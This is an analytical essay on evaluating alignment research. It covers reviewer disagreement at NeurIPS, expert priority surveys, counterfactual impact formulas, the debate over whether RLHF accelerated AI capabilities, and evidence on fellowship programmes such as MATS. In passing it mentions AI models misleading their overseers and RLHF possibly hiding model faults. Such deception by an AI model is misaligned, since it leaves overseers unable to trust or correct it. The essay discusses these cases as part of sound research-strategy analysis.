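Cortes and Lawrence looked up the papers' citations seven years later to see whether reviewers' scores had predicted them. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between a paper's score and its citations (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero. Reviewers' answers to a separate question, about whether the paper might have a major impact, did slightly better, at 0.16. The best predictor was how confident reviewers felt in their own reviews, at 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clear writing makes reviewers more confident and later attracts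 citations. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, the correlation between score and citations was 0.22. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

These figures probably understate the reviewers' skill, because nearly all the accepted papers had scored well, and a narrow range of scores makes any correlation harder to see. Citations also reflect other researchers' attention and approval, so they can't show which papers were right. Still, reviewers seem to have been better at recognising weak papers than at predicting which good ones would matter.

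Huang (2026) reports in *The Review Lottery* that nobody has repeated the NeurIPS experiment since 2021. Huang, an independent researcher, instead used public review scores from ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, to simulate second committees for 2017–2025. The simulated committees disagreed on 20–25% of papers, with no clear trend over time. This exploratory estimate may be too low, since the same method gave 21.9% for the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, when the true figure was 26.6%. The strain on reviewers has certainly grown. NeurIPS submissions rose from 9,122 in 2021 to 30,709 in 2026, according to *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026).

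Liu and colleagues tried to make reviews depend less on luck by having a language model fill in a checklist of common criticisms for each paper before the reviewers judge it. In a study with 20 people, the checklist cut the error in their ranking of papers from 0.48 to 0.22. But the researchers measured error against the conference's ranking, so the checklist brought people closer to other reviewers' judgements, which may have been wrong.

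Most NeurIPS papers aren't about alignment, and their reviewers usually have experimental results to judge by. Reviewers of conceptual alignment research have less evidence, so there is little reason to expect them to agree more often than NeurIPS reviewers do. A funder can reduce the effect of luck by asking several people who haven't discussed the work with each other, though they may still all make the same mistake.

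### What surveys of priorities measure

Surveys collect more opinions, but the result depends heavily on who answers. *Big Picture AI Safety* reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts, held between March 2023 and February 2024. The interviewer asked them to rely on their own understanding as far as possible rather than defer to others. Seven found a takeover by misaligned AI at least somewhat plausible as the route to disaster, and two explicitly disagreed. Mechanistic interpretability was the most popular research direction, with six in favour and two against. Four favoured black-box evaluations, which test a model through its outward behaviour. The experts reached no consensus about the field's mistakes, though a lack of independent thought was a common complaint.

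These counts are minimums, because the interviewer didn't raise every subject with everyone. Six votes for interpretability don't mean that the other eleven people opposed it. The interviewer looked for senior people with varied opinions and backgrounds, but also for people who were easy to reach. Everyone interviewed took the risk from AI at least somewhat seriously. Nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was available, although many interviewees criticised it.

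The interviews are now mainly a record of what people favoured at the time. Neel Nanda placed mechanistic interpretability in the "big if true" category. In 2025 he and his colleagues at Google DeepMind reported negative results on sparse autoencoders. Those results show how soon a popular priority can need revising, but they don't prove the six supporters wrong, since sparse autoencoders are only one method and Nanda had described the field as a gamble.

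O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, put numbers on priorities. They asked researchers to rate 105 areas of AI reliability and security, a broader subject than alignment, on two five-point scales. An area's importance was how strongly people agreed that solving its core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. Its tractability was how strongly they agreed that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. The ranking used the product:

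promise = mean importance × mean tractability

Of the 76 areas with enough ratings to rank, forecasting which new abilities will emerge as models grow came first, with a score of 21.25 (5.00 × 4.25). Evaluations of deception and scheming came third, debate 32nd, and eliciting latent knowledge 39th.

A single rating could change the order of the areas. O'Brien and colleagues invited 515 researchers and 53 took part, so only three people rated the importance of the top area. If one of them had given it a 3 instead of a 5, its score would have dropped to 18.4 and it would have ranked sixth.

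An average rating can also hide disagreement. Feature and circuit analysis, a central part of mechanistic interpretability, came 60th, with a mean importance of 3.43 from seven raters and a variance of 2.95. Ratings of 5, 5, 5, 4, 2, 2 and 1 would give those figures. A funder who saw only the average might conclude that experts found the area mediocre, when some may have thought it vital and others nearly useless. The survey is more informative about the detection of hidden capabilities in models, which came sixth, because sixteen people rated it and largely agreed.

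Participants rated only the areas in which they claimed expertise. This was a reasonable way to get informed answers, but people who think an area is worthless seldom become experts in it, and experts may want to believe that another $10 million would help their area. Of the 53 participants, 52 found at least one area both important and tractable. O'Brien and colleagues treat this as a strong signal for funders, but it would be stronger if participants had rated fields other than their own. The two-year limit also favours research with quick results, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge, so the ranking can't be used to answer Wentworth's complaint that the field neglects its hardest problems.

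In 2023 a programme officer at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, asked 47 senior people working on AI risk a narrower question, whether funding better measurements of what language models can do would do more good than harm. She wanted to fund this work, but thought the results might also attract investment and speed up capabilities research. She consulted them because she was worried about the unilateralist's curse. If any one of many people can go ahead with a plan alone, the most optimistic of them will, even when most of the others think it is a mistake.

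Thirty of the 47 replied. Twenty-five thought the plan was positive or leaned that way, one leaned negative, and four had no idea. Even if the other 17 had all been opposed, supporters would have been a narrow majority.

Her influence over the answers is harder to rule out. She chose the 47 people herself, told them she wanted to launch the project, and had considerable influence over funding in the field. The replies were not anonymous, so anyone hoping for a future grant had a reason to be agreeable. One critic argued that an independent party should have run the survey. Most respondents described their views as largely independent, but people don't always know how much they defer to others.

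The poll was still useful for finding out whether she was about to override most of her colleagues, but it was weaker evidence that the measurements would do more good than harm. Open Philanthropy went ahead, and O'Brien and colleagues put its grants for benchmarks of AI agents at $25 million. One undecided respondent feared that such tests would create a false sense of security, and that nobody had a workable plan for responding if they revealed a danger. These worries were more useful than a vote because a funder can look into them.

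### Asking for feedback that is evidence

A researcher who asks colleagues what they think of her paper mostly learns whether they like it or want her to think they do. Participants' ratings of training programmes and people's estimates of their own productivity have a similar weakness. She will learn more from questions that are hard to answer just by being polite.

She could ask for predictions. Suppose her new probe detects lies in one model, and she asks five colleagues how likely it is to work on a second model she hasn't tried. If most of them say 20% and it works, the result is much more impressive than if they had all expected it. Cortes and Lawrence made similar predictions before the results of their own experiment came out. Cortes predicted that the committees would disagree on 25% of papers and Lawrence predicted 20%, while the median answer in a public forecast was about 30%.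 The true figure was 25.9%. People seem to be worse at predicting how their own work will do. In 2021 the median author put a paper's chance of acceptance at about 70%, but only about 26% of papers were accepted.

Colleagues may raise their estimates a little out of politeness, or because they share the researcher's funder and might suffer if the project looked like a failure. They have less reason to do this if only the researcher sees the numbers and she keeps a record of how accurate each person has been. Deference is most harmful when a senior colleague answers first, because the other four may repeat that number, so she should collect all five answers in writing before anyone discusses them.

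She could also ask readers what they have done differently since reading the paper. It is easy to write "This will be very useful", but if someone claims to have cancelled an experiment because of her result, she can ask which one. People may still exaggerate the paper's role out of politeness. A reader may also have changed course because a famous name was on the paper, or because he and she share a funder that likes its grantees to use each other's work. In those cases the paper did influence people's work, but she learns little about whether its finding is true.

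A researcher's peers may be the wrong people to ask whether her work is useful. If she built an auditing tool to help developers decide whether a model is safe to release, she should give it to developers and see whether they catch flaws they would otherwise have missed. Other researchers might admire an elegant tool that no developer would use, or dismiss a crude one that works. Busy users tend to abandon a tool that doesn't help them, even if they praise it, so continued use is better evidence than praise. Continued use is weaker evidence if a shared funder expects them to use the tool, or if they assume that anything from a famous laboratory must work and blame themselves when it doesn't. Much conceptual research is meant for other researchers, or for developers of systems that don't exist yet, so a researcher doing such work may have only her peers to ask.

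The most uncomfortable request a researcher can make of her colleagues is for the strongest reason to stop her project. Many would never volunteer that a project looks hopeless, but may admit it if she asks directly. Some will still offer only a safe complaint, such as that she needs more experiments. She can then ask what result would make them abandon the project if it were theirs. People on the same grant may withhold criticism to protect it, and rivals for the next grant may exaggerate the project's flaws. Deferential colleagues will often repeat a leading figure's published objection, which she has probably heard. It helps to include someone outside her usual circle of funders and collaborators, and to have a third person pass on the answers without names.

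A colleague's answer should be specific enough for the researcher to act on. For example, if he expects her probe to fail on any model that has learned to lie in a second language, she can test that next week. Saying only that the probe won't scale gives her little to test.

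## What would have happened without the research?

Suppose a researcher's new lie-detecting probe works, and none of her colleagues' objections holds up. If another team would have built the same probe six months later, she has given the field six months' use of it. For a discovery, then, counterfactual impact is usually the value of having it earlier:

impact = value of the result per year × years until someone else would have found it

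If a probe provides 10 units of value a year and a rival would have built it six months later, its impact is 5 units, however long people use it. The impact is larger if later discoveries depend on the probe, because they may also arrive six months sooner.

### Results with a deadline

Alignment researchers often care less about how long people have a result than about whether they have it in time, for example before a company trains a system that could overpower its developers. The impact is then a difference between two probabilities:

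impact = P(result in time with the work) − P(result in time without it)

Suppose that other people would find the result at a rate of 0.5 a year, which means an average wait of two years, and that developers need it within two years. The chance that the others succeed in time is

1 − e^(−0.5 × 2) = 1 − e^(−1) ≈ 63%

A team that delivers the result now raises the chance from about 63% to 100%, so it adds about 37 percentage points. Few projects are certain to succeed, though. A team with a 40% chance of succeeding, independent of whether the others succeed, adds 0.4 × 37, or about 15 points.

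The answer depends heavily on the rate at which others would find the result, which is the hardest number to know. Delivering the result now adds 82 points if that rate is 0.1 a year, but less than 2 points if it is 2 a year. A constant rate is also a simplification, because the result may be impossible to find until a better model exists, and several teams may then find it within weeks.

A researcher choosing a problem faces a trade-off, because problems that nobody else is close to solving are often unusually hard. If others have a 5% chance of solving a hard problem in time, a researcher who also has a 5% chance raises the probability that it is solved in time by 4.75 percentage points. If others have a 90% chance of solving a popular problem in time, a researcher with a 50% chance raises that probability by 5 points.

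### How often does someone else get there?

The sociologist Robert Merton called discoveries that several people make independently "multiples" and those that only one person makes "singletons". In 1961 he reported on 264 multiples that he and Elinor Barber had studied, of which 179 had two discoverers and the rest had more. He argued that multiples are normal in science and that many apparent singletons would have become multiples if the first announcement had not stopped rivals from continuing their work. His list can't show what share of discoveries are multiples, because he and Barber had set out to collect multiples.

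Because rivals stop working on a result once they read about it, the historical record can seriously understate how replaceable a discovery was. Suppose rivals would find a result at a rate of 0.5 a year, and the winner takes six months to publish. A rival has only a 22% chance of finding it during those six months. The other 78% of such discoveries will look like singletons, even though someone else would have made them about two years later on average.

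In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein identified some of these rivals using a shared database where biologists deposit the protein structures they work out. Biologists usually do this before they publish, so the database shows which teams were working on the same structure at the same time. Most losing teams still published, and their papers received about 45% of the combined citations of the winning and losing papers. But these teams had already finished most of the work. A team that read the winner's paper a year earlier in its own project and switched to another would not appear in the database.

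John Wentworth, who compared alignment researchers to a drunk searching under a streetlight, looked instead at how close other people were before a discovery. He asked readers of an online forum for discoveries that nobody else was close to making, because he thought researchers who want a large counterfactual impact should probably learn from them. One of his examples was Claude Shannon's information theory. The closest earlier work he knew of came about twenty years before Shannon's, and he thought nobody had got much closer in between.

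Another of Wentworth's examples, Einstein's special relativity, was less convincing. He thought others had the mathematics but had not understood what it meant. A reader replied that Einstein himself thought the theory was "ripe for discovery" in 1905, and suggested general relativity as a better case. A long quiet period before a discovery is only moderate evidence that the quiet would have continued without the discoverer, because whatever made the discovery possible for one person may have made it possible for others too.

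Gregor Mendel's laws of heredity avoid this difficulty. He published them in 1866, biologists mostly ignored them, and several scientists rediscovered them around 1900. Those scientists hadn't dropped the problem on hearing that Mendel had solved it, so he really was decades ahead. But as another reader pointed out, his lead seems to have made little difference, because hardly anyone used the laws in the meantime. An alignment result that no developer adopts until others rediscover it would have the same problem.

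Alignment has at least one clear case of multiple discovery, inoculation prompting, which two teams studied at the same time. A funder assessing a newer idea could ask who else had a draft or a half-finished experiment when the paper came out. The answers would be incomplete, but asking within months is much better than searching the published record years later.

### Corrections to the estimate

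The researcher's choice of project gained the full 37 points only if she would otherwise have done nothing useful. If her next best project would have added 15 points to the chance of an equally important result, her choice gained only 22. A similar correction applies to jobs. If she takes a post that another good candidate would have filled, her impact is the difference between her work and his in that post, plus the value of what he does instead, minus the value of what she would have done elsewhere. Staff at training programmes make the same kind of comparison when they ask participants what they would have done without the programme.

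The money for the probe could also have been spent on something else. If a foundation funds the probe by turning down another alignment project, the loss of that project counts against the probe. If the money comes from a new donor who would otherwise have given it to an art museum, the museum loses a donation but alignment research loses nothing.

A finding that also advances capabilities may bring the deadline closer for everyone. Suppose that alignment needs this result and n others, and that people would find each one independently at a rate of 0.5 a year. Delivering the result now also helps companies build better products, which shortens the deadline from 24 months to 21. Each of the other results then has a 58.3% chance of arriving in time instead of 63.2%, and the chance of having everything is

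without the work: 0.632ⁿ⁺¹

with the work: 0.583ⁿ

If only one other result is needed, the work raises the chance from 40% to 58%. If six others are needed, it lowers the chance from 4.0% to 3.9%, and with more than six, it lowers the chance by a larger proportion. These figures are invented, but they help explain why people disagree so strongly about research that advances both alignment and capabilities. Someone who thinks alignment is nearly solved may accept a three-month acceleration that someone who thinks most of the work remains would consider disastrous.

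### Learning from human feedback

The most disputed case is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. From many such choices, a reward model learns to give each answer a score r, so that

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If the two scores are equal, the predicted chance is 50%, and if A scores one point higher, it is 73%. Developers then train the language model to give answers that score highly, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. This lets them train for qualities such as helpfulness, which people can recognise but can't easily define in a formula.

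Paul Christiano worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He saw it as a first step towards techniques such as debate. OpenAI later used RLHF in its InstructGPT models and then in ChatGPT, whose release in November 2022 brought a great deal of money and attention to AI. In January 2023 Christiano published a defence of his work, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*.

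He thinks it is hard to make progress on difficult alignment problems before putting basic solutions into practice. A researcher who proposes a fix for a future failure of RLHF will persuade few people if nobody has built RLHF or seen it fail. Building it also shows which predicted failures are real. Debate and several related proposals also rely mainly on a reward learned from an expensive human judge, so the early work gave researchers practice with it.

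Christiano also responds to the claim that RLHF covers up problems, which CeSIA raised as a possible example of harm. He says that researchers can still train models without RLHF, and that RLHF makes it easier to produce realistic examples of a model misleading its overseers. He expects that without RLHF, developers would have hidden the same faults with cruder fixes. That seems right for faults that customers notice, but it is less reassuring for any fault that RLHF hides better than a cruder fix would.

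He thinks safety researchers' accidental contribution to capabilities should usually be small, because they are a small part of the AI workforce and are not trying to speed up capabilities. In a footnote he added later, he "wildly" guesses that he was among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI but not among the top 10, and that his work on RLHF and early language models sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent. He thinks this may have brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is about four days.

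### What would ChatGPT have been without it?

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where Christiano published his defence, thinks the harm was far greater. He estimates that ChatGPT did as much for capabilities research as about $10 billion of extra investment, by raising OpenAI's value and starting a race between Google and Microsoft. In his view, RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, so most of the credit or blame belongs to it. He also argues that nobody else was about to do the same thing. ChatGPT came about two and a half years after GPT-3 (he put the gap at one and a half), and the only other capabilities-focused company he knew of with its own RLHF system was Anthropic, which employed many of the same people.

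Christiano replied that RLHF had made only a modest difference between two earlier OpenAI models. He thought ChatGPT succeeded because it was built for conversation and easy for ordinary people to use, and because the public had not realised how good language models already were. OpenAI could have achieved much the same effect with supervised learning, by training a model to imitate examples of good conversations. The public would have noticed how good the models were anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out.

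Christiano also thought somebody else would probably have developed RLHF. John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, specialised in reinforcement learning, so Christiano expected that Schulman would have developed RLHF or something equally good. If the industry had never adopted RLHF, Christiano thought the most likely reason would be that a cruder method worked just as well.

Habryka assumes that without the early work the public would have had no good chatbot for some time, while Christiano assumes it would have had one fairly soon, perhaps by another method. An experiment could partly test Christiano's claim about methods by giving people two chatbots that differ only in whether they were trained with RLHF or by imitation. It couldn't show when another company would have released a chatbot or how investors would have reacted.

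Christiano's other main objection is that Habryka's reasoning assigns too much credit in total. The founding of OpenAI, Google's decisions and the invention of the transformer (the design behind modern language models) also affected investment in AI, and he says the shares of the variation in investment explained by each influence can't add up to far more than 100%. That is a good reason to doubt that RLHF explains most of that variation. But counterfactual impacts don't have to add up to 100%. If a popular chatbot needed both a large language model and RLHF, removing either would have removed the chatbot's whole effect, so the people behind each could truthfully claim all of it.

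Habryka has a stronger point about consistency. He remembers RLHF researchers arguing that their work was valuable because it probably wouldn't happen without them. If that was true, they can't excuse the harm by saying that others would have done the same work. Christiano could answer that OpenAI's commercial teams would have built a chatbot but would not have used it to prepare for debate. That is coherent, but it means he can claim credit only for the preparation and whatever time it saved. He concedes that most follow-up work on RLHF did not succeed very well with GPT-3, and calls this the most compelling argument against the work's impact. If the next steps had to wait for better models anyway, starting early saved less time.

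### When "someone else" is a colleague

The dispute became much broader in August 2026, when Richard Ngo argued in *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization* that alignment researchers had played a major part in advancing capabilities, and that no widely used definition of "alignment research" now describes something robustly good for the world. Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then at OpenAI, includes himself in the criticism.

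Much of his evidence is about how chatbots came to exist. Alignment-minded researchers at OpenAI worked on WebGPT, which could browse the internet, partly because they thought a model that could look things up would be more honest. A researcher from that period described ChatGPT to him as "WebGPT minus the Web". Geoffrey Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind, helped start its first large language model, and led work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF and presented as alignment research. DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, later said, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." For its first paper, Anthropic built a general assistant and called it a laboratory for alignment.

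Ngo suspects that the people behind ChatGPT justified building it by saying that someone else would if they didn't. But the group most likely to do so was other researchers concerned about alignment, who could give the same justification. He calls this a colossal coordination failure.

The delay if one company holds back can be much shorter than the delay if several do. As a rough example, suppose that three companies with alignment researchers would each produce a popular chatbot at a rate of 0.5 a year, and everyone else together at a rate of 0.25. The average wait for the first one is 1 ÷ 1.75 years, or about 7 months. If one company holds back, the wait is 1 ÷ 1.25 years, or 9.6 months, so each company can correctly say that its own work shortened the wait by less than three months. If all three hold back, the wait is four years.

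Christiano's estimate of a few days may therefore be roughly right about his own effect but weak evidence about the whole community's. One of Ngo's critics puts the community's total acceleration of AI at no more than two to four years. That is also a guess, but it is hundreds of times larger than Christiano's estimate.

How much the community could have delayed depends on how quickly outsiders would have caught up. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, a reply to an earlier part of Ngo's series, argues that the lead of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic was fragile. On one index of AI capabilities, Meta's best model in July 2024 was one point behind Anthropic's, and a year later xAI's was one point behind one of OpenAI's best. An agreement would have had to include rivals as well as the three leaders. This is good evidence about 2024 and 2025 but weaker for 2020, because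 Meta and xAI built those models after ChatGPT had shown what to aim for.

Ngo's evidence that RLHF was essential is weaker than his account of who built the chatbots. He cites OpenAI's report that people preferred answers from an InstructGPT model to those from a GPT-3 model more than 100 times larger. He says the larger model had already had supervised training, but OpenAI's summary calls it simply GPT-3. If it had no such training, the result shows only that RLHF is far better than no extra training, which Christiano never denied. Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, told Ngo that the comparison probably overstated RLHF's advantage because InstructGPT had trained on the preferences of people like those judging it. Ngo accepted that correcting for this might greatly reduce the advantage, but he still finds it suspicious that Christiano's defence didn't discuss the result.

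### Faster now, slower later?

Christiano also argued for accepting some acceleration because it leaves less room for a sudden jump in progress later. If companies avoid an easy improvement for years, they may make all the delayed progress at once, when they have far more computing power. People in AI safety call this unused potential an "overhang". In his view, bringing progress forward also gives people more time to study systems that are nearly dangerous, when safety research is most useful.

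Ngo thinks people used this argument to excuse what they already wanted to do. One group would speed up algorithms and another would speed up investment, each assuming that some other shortage would limit the total effect. Meanwhile, ChatGPT helped attract the money that relieves shortages, and AI investment accounted for 39% of US real GDP growth in the first nine months of 2025. Some safety researchers now believe that AI systems may soon improve their own software very quickly without more chips. If so, Ngo thinks acceleration has mainly brought that moment closer.

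One commenter replied that Ngo had misunderstood the claim. Everyone agreed that faster progress would bring dangerous systems sooner, but those systems would have fewer chips to run on, so their self-improvement would be slower. Another commenter accepted the logic but thought the timing had turned out badly, because rapid self-improvement now seems likely to coincide with the steepest growth in chip investment. The argument for acceleration is therefore valid under some conditions, but relying on it required people to predict the supply of chips years in advance, and some of them now think events have weakened it.

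### Is alignment research still good by default?

Ngo says he can't reliably do the large-scale reasoning about consequences needed to know whether accelerating AI was bad overall. He mainly objects that the field accepted arguments about what would otherwise have happened from people who stood to gain money, status or excitement from believing them. Because such arguments are hard to check, he now wants people to treat them as rationalisation unless the person making them has shown they are willing to act against their own interests, for example by criticising an employer.

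A commenter objected that Ngo can't discredit the field without estimating how much harm it did. The people he criticises mostly agreed that speeding up AI was bad in itself but thought other benefits outweighed it, so pointing to the speed-up doesn't show they were wrong by their own standards. The commenter also thought Ngo's rule would exclude too many good plans, and preferred a field where people honestly try to estimate consequences, even if they sometimes fool themselves. Ngo's rule would protect against self-deception, but nobody could use it to judge whether a particular project does more good than harm.

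The most detailed defence came from Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on supervising AI systems when their work is hard to check. He saw his own policy in Christiano's choices and said he ought to abandon it if it had made things worse. He isn't convinced that it did, because Ngo gives little attention to the benefits. Present systems do much less damage than they could, people can mostly read their reasoning, and they are somewhat useful for tasks without clear right answers. Marks thinks earlier alignment research probably deserves part of the credit.

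He also defends doing RLHF before debate. If researchers had tried debate first and it had worked, they could not have told whether the success came from the debate or only from the human ratings used in it. He does not think commercial value discredits alignment work, since many of the faults customers complain about are alignment faults. Ngo agrees that several things have gone better than expected but attributes most of this to luck. He softened his view of RLHF slightly on learning that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's leading pessimists, had liked a follow-up paper, and said the work might have been a reasonable bet that only looks bad in hindsight.

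Another participant made the replaceability argument against Marks's kind of work. AI companies have a strong incentive to fix faults that customers and executives can see, so they would eventually fix them without help from people worried about catastrophe. Fixing these faults early only lets the companies move faster, which leaves fewer years to work on problems that nobody can yet see clearly. The participant concluded that commercially useful safety work is probably worse than useless unless someone has a specific argument otherwise.

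A reply objected that a fault can be obvious enough for a company to patch long before it is obvious enough for the world to stop and wait for a proper solution. The company may then keep going with a poor patch, so better work on a visible problem could still matter. The objection is persuasive for faults that need a careful fix, but less so for simple ones that any competent product team could handle.

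When researchers withhold a finding because they fear it will do harm, what happens next gives some evidence of how replaceable they were. Janus, a pseudonymous researcher, knew about chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering, more than a year before it became widely known. Ngo understands that she avoided publicising it because she feared it would speed up capabilities. Others found it anyway, so secrecy could have caused only a limited delay. Another researcher who had urged colleagues to keep the idea quiet now says it is unclear whether that made any difference.

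Even the direction of the effect can be uncertain. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said the company had a usable chatbot before ChatGPT and held it back to avoid accelerating the AI race. Ngo credits Anthropic for this, while one commenter wishes the company had released the chatbot and won the users who went to OpenAI.

Ngo suggests that researchers choose as if they were deciding for many people in a similar position. In the example with three companies, a researcher would then weigh a delay of more than three years instead of a delay of less than three months. Marks asks himself whether he would be glad for every AI developer to have his results, although he admits he publishes less than he used to, partly because some of his work has commercial value.

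Researchers also get few rewards for holding back ideas that could advance AI capabilities. A member of a research group in Prague recalled that in early 2023 the group had several ideas for making language models more capable, including giving them space to write out their thoughts. The group wrote up none of these ideas and worked on theory instead. It got almost no credit for this, and for some time had trouble keeping people and finding funding. Another commenter noted that such decisions would be hard to reward, since anyone can claim to have held something back.

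## Do training and coaching make alignment researchers more productive?

A funder who can't tell which projects to support may prefer to train the people who will run future ones. MATS, which trained some of the team behind *Inoculation Prompting*, pairs new researchers with experienced mentors for about three months. For summer 2026, it offered each fellow a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing, plus housing and meals. MATS reports that about 80% of its alumni now work directly in AI safety or security, but many of them might have done so without the program.

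### What alumni report

In 2024 MATS published a survey of alumni from its first four programmes, to which 72 people (46% of those alumni) replied. Of the respondents, 49% had jobs or internships in alignment and another 29% did alignment research independently. 68% had published alignment research during or since the programme, most often as a post on LessWrong.

Little is known about the 54% who didn't reply. If none of them worked on alignment, the true share would be 36% instead of 78%, and if all of them did, it would be 90%. People who have done well in a field are probably more willing to answer a survey from the programme that helped them, so the true share is more likely below 78% than above it.

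MATS also asked respondents whether their publication would have happened without the programme, and 78% said it "possibly" or "probably" would not have. 10% said MATS had brought their publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said one to six months. Only 8% said it had made the work much better. The 78% is less impressive than it sounds, because someone who saw a 20% chance that the paper depended on MATS could honestly have answered "possibly".

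MATS got 123 replies to a second survey in late 2025. When alumni explained how the programme had helped them, 32 mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference. Better skills should make someone more productive, and connections may lead to useful collaborations, but a stronger CV or a reference may only change who gets hired.

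The second survey's career figures are hard to use. The written summary puts 50–80% or more of respondents at AI safety organisations, while the table beside it gives 83–100% for each group of fellows. MATS advises treating the results as an upper bound because successful alumni were more likely to reply.

In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay looked up 647 people from nine fellowships on LinkedIn instead of surveying them. He estimated that about 80% still worked in AI safety, though he made these judgements quickly and without a formal definition. His figure matches the one from MATS, but that is weak evidence that fellowships work, because programmes that chose people already determined to enter the field would have similar results even if they taught them nothing.

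### The cost of an extra researcher

AI Safety Camp, a cheaper programme, puts people interested in the field into small teams to work on a project for a few weeks. Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, which the camp's organisers commissioned, tries to count only the researchers who would not have joined the field without the camp.

Only 24 people, about 10% of all participants, answered Arb's survey, so Arb also traced the publications of 101 people from three earlier camps. Not counting camp projects, 21 of them first published on AI after the camp. Eight of those 21 had no earlier research experience in AI or a related field, and so had plausibly changed direction. The costs below are the organisers' proposed budget of $60,000–300,000 a year divided by the number of new researchers each method would predict from 100 participants.

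| Who counts as a new researcher | Share | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| First AI publication came after the camp | 21 of 101 (20.8%) | $2,900–14,000 |
| Same, without people who had research experience | 8 of 101 (7.9%) | $7,600–38,000 |
| Survey respondents who called the camp pivotal | 4 of 24 (16.7%) | $3,600–18,000 |
| Same four people, as a share of all participants | 4 of 249 (1.6%) | $37,000–187,000 |

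Arb Research settled on a range of 5–10%, which gives a cost of $6,000–60,000 per new researcher. Its summary gives the middle of that range, $12,000–30,000, and AI Safety Camp quoted only those middle figures when it appealed for money. The lowest share in the table is probably too pessimistic, since it assumes that the camp had no effect on anyone who didn't answer the survey. The 7.9% is also uncertain, because with only 8 such people among 101, chance alone gives a 95% confidence interval of about 4–15%.

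Arb found that grants for people to train themselves in AI safety cost about $53,000 a year, so the camp looks like good value by comparison. But Arb acknowledges that participants were already interested in AI safety and might have become researchers anyway, and that it could not judge the quality of their research. The assessors were also not entirely independent of the camp. Holton and Yagudin, who wrote the assessment, disclose that Arb's directors had attended the camp, and one of Arb's founders was among the respondents who called it pivotal.

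### Applicants who narrowly missed out

In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026), Laura Thomas-Walters checked what 17 programmes had published about their own impact and found that none had compared its participants with similar people who did not take part. She thinks the most significant finding in the first MATS survey is that 30% of respondents would have taken part without any stipend. People that motivated might well have found another way into alignment research.

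Admission makes the problem worse, because a selective programme chooses the people most likely to succeed without it. MATS (2026) reports that about 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 programme and about 120 received offers. Suppose that 80% of those 120 go on to work in alignment. If 70% of the 120 would have done so anyway, the programme adds 12 researchers, at $270,000 each in stipends and computing budgets alone. If only 40% would have done so anyway, it adds 48, at $67,500 each. An alumni survey would show the same 80% in both cases.

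Thomas-Walters suggests comparing the last applicants a programme admitted with those who just missed out. Statisticians call one version of this a regression discontinuity design. It uses the scores that applicants received and fits

outcome = a + b × (score − cut-off) + e × admitted

where "admitted" is 1 for people who got in and 0 for the rest. The term with b allows for stronger applicants doing better anyway. Any sudden jump in outcomes at the cut-off, e, is the estimated effect of the programme. She proposes checking who works full-time on AI safety eighteen months after the admission decision, which researchers could mostly do from public profiles.

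The comparison is fair only if applicants just above and just below the admission cutoff are nearly alike. Evidence from MATS suggests they would be. In three earlier cohorts, application information explained only 8–34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of the fellows, so a small difference in application scores predicts little about those ratings.

MATS would be an awkward place to run this study, however. Mentors rank their own applicants, so there is no single cut-off score, and the closest thing to a near-miss group is the 63 or so people on the 2026 waiting list. Some of them will probably get in later, since MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* found that about 26% of applicants had applied before. Others will join a different fellowship. The study would then measure what MATS adds when similar programmes are available. That would help a funder decide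 whether to expand MATS, but it would be weaker evidence of whether training works at all.

Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, says that without the programme, junior researchers would move to a research hub and hope that a mentor answers their emails. If he is right, rejected applicants should do noticeably worse, and comparing applicants who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed would show this. He also says the programme's main goal is to get talented people into safety careers as fast as possible, whether or not they would have got there eventually. The same study could test whether it does so by comparing how long each group took to find a first job in alignment.

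A harder problem is that near-miss comparisons don't measure a program's effect on its strongest participants, who may matter far more than the rest. Staff at MATS thought it plausible that the top one to five scholars in a cohort accounted for most of its impact. Thomas-Walters thinks such people are also the most likely to succeed without help. Neither view has much evidence behind it, because there is no comparison group for the strongest applicants.

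### Practising how to think

Some people hope to improve researchers' thinking directly. Raymond Arnold, who designs software for an online forum, proposed a way to do this in *Feedbackloop-first Rationality*. He was particularly interested in alignment because its most respected researchers disagree even about what counts as good thinking on the subject.

Arnold began with physics puzzles that need little mathematics. He would solve one, aiming to be 95% sure of his answer, then check it, work out how he could have thought better, and pick another puzzle. In a second loop around this one, he planned to check whether he was getting better at the puzzles in general. In the outermost loop, he planned to check whether he was getting better at his job and look for exercises that would help with it more.

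Arnold's method depends on progress in the inner loops, where feedback is quick, carrying over to the outer loop, where it is slow. To make that more likely, he also asked people at his trial workshops which skills they lacked at work and what exercises might build them.

He wanted to find out fairly quickly whether the training worked, and to give up if it didn't. In reply to a critic, he said he would probably stop if six months had not produced much better exercises than the physics puzzles. This was an unusually clear commitment, but better exercises would not have shown that the training improved anyone's thinking.

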